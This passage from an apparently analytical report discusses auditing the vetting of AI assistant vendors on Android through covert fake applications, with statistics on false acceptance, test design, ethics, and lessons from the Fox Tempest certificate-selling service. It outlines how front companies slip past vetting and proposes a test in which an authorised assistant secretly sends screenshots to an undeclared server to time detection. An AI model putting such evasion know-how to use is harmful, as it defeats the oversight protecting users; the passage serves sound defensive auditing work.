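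Android's certifiers could face the same objection. The Commission could reduce the risk by writing evidence sharing into the programme's terms and giving applicants a way to correct mistakes. If certifiers can't share evidence, 49% is probably too low for a patient vendor that can try each of them in turn. It may be too high for a scammer who reuses a phone number.

### Testing with authorised fake applications

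An operator can estimate its false acceptance rate by having a small team submit fake applications without telling the assessors. The Defense Logistics Agency's inspector general did something similar after GAO's test, running seven probes between December 2017 and March 2018, and judged the new controls effective.

Seven fakes are too few to establish much. Even if the staff caught all seven, the true admission rate for similar fakes could be as high as 35%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. When every fake is caught, that limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of fakes.

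| Fake applications | Admitted | Upper limit on the true admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 35% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Catching all twenty fakes does not prove that the admission rate is near zero. If the true rate were 14%, the assessors would still catch all twenty about one time in twenty. To show that the rate is below 1%, an operator would need to submit 299 fakes without a single admission. That is impractical for Android, which may not have 299 real applicants.

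The limit also applies only to fronts like the ones in the test. Twenty clumsy fakes with empty offices reveal nothing about a vendor that builds a working product. An operator would learn more from a mixture:

- **A dozen cheap fakes.** Each has a newly registered company and a plausible website, and costs about what a scammer might spend.
- **Six companies with a real but hidden connection.** They might share a lender, a signing key or a telephone number with a banned developer, so that the test measures whether assessors find it.
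- **Two expensive fronts.** They have a working assistant, competent engineers and references who will answer the telephone.

Two expensive fronts are too few to estimate the percentage that get through, but the testers can record how much time and money they needed. If one gets in after four months and €60,000, the operator has learned roughly what a determined adversary would have to spend. It can repeat the exercise after changing a check and see whether getting in takes more time or money. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) similarly compares changes in financial regulation with repeated tests of company agents.

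The team has to decide in advance what counts as detecting a fake applicant. If an assessor refuses a fake applicant because a page is missing, vetting has stopped it without detecting the deception, and a real front company would just send the page. A refusal should count as a detection only if the assessor recorded a suspicion connected to the deception. By this standard, it isn't clear that the two refusals GAO received in 2015 were both detections.

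Testers face limits that criminals don't. GAO's investigators said, for example, that they had to keep the radioactive material under proper control. An Android tester shouldn't forge identity documents, lie to a company register or let a fake assistant reach the public. The team could use real companies with consenting directors, have a lawyer approve the plan, and stop each test once the application is approved. These rules make the fakes somewhat easier to catch than real fronts, so the results will overstate how well vetting catches real fronts.

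The tests also deceive assessors and take up their time. Findley, Nielson and Sharman defend such experiments as a way to hold rich and powerful organisations to account. That defence is easier to accept for a global bank than for an employee who misses one fake out of twenty. The operator should use the results to improve the checks, not to discipline assessors.

Self-testing can also produce unreliable or incomplete results. GAO reports that the US Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, found the pass rates from one of its own covert testing programmes unreliable. Some airports had also failed to report other test results. If Google tested the outside certifiers, it would also have a conflict of interest, because it has argued against their independence and would benefit if they failed. A separate body should send the same fake applications to Google and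 every certifier, and publish all the results.

Fake applications measure only false acceptance. To estimate false rejection, the operator could give a random sample of refused applications to a second assessor who doesn't know the first decision. If the second assessor would have approved 30 out of 100, the operator should find out why. The two assessors might make the same mistakes, so their agreement wouldn't prove that a refusal was right.

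Testers can also check supervision after approval. They could run an authorised assistant on test phones that only they use, start sending screenshots to an undeclared server, and time how long the operator takes to notice. CA/Browser Forum records a consensus that fast detection and revocation are critical, because no realistic vetting will fully exclude a rich adversary. The certificate industry does badly at this, as Zhao and colleagues found that issuers had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates in their data that had been used to sign malware.

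### Higher costs and more evidence

Imperfect vetting may still be worthwhile, because it can make access harder to get and leave evidence that helps investigators later. CA/Browser Forum's minutes support the first point, since they describe stronger checks as filtering out small-time criminals. Steven Masada, who heads Microsoft's digital crimes unit, similarly said that closing Fox Tempest made criminals' work "harder and more expensive" but wasn't "one and done", as quoted in Axios' *Microsoft disrupts service selling fake certificates to ransomware gangs* (2026).

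A higher cost deters only adversaries who expect to gain less than that from the access. Fox Tempest presumably had customers because a ransomware gang that expects a six-figure payment can easily afford $5,000.

Specialist sellers can also weaken the deterrent. A scammer who could never pass identity validation could pay Fox Tempest, which had learned how to pass it and spread its costs over many customers. Agent certificates should be harder to sell this way, because each belongs to a particular assistant and the operator can watch what that assistant does. A seller could still sell the whole company, including its certificate and users.

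Evading vetting can become harder again if the operator keeps responding. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) says that the company disabled accounts, revoked certificates and added protections, and that the group adapted each time. In February 2026 the group moved its customers to rented virtual machines, and later it tried to switch to another company's signing service. After Microsoft obtained a court order, its investigators tried to buy another certificate, and Axios reports that the seller told them the service was no longer working properly. This is decent evidence that the service was disrupted, but not that its customers stopped attacking people.

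Vetting can produce useful evidence even when a front company passes, because the company still has to submit documents, use an email address and pay somebody. According to the CA/Browser Forum, certificate issuers that receive a report about one certificate often find others through the customer's contact and account details, and revoke several at once. Different people hired to pose as directors in video interviews also appeared in front of the same background, a clue nobody would have seen if the issuers had asked only for documents.

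A new rule can also destroy some of this evidence. About 95% of abused certificates were valid for one year, according to one participant in the industry meeting, while honest businesses often chose three years, so a one-year certificate was a mild warning sign. Limiting everyone to one year would make criminals renew more often, but certificate length would no longer help distinguish them from honest businesses.
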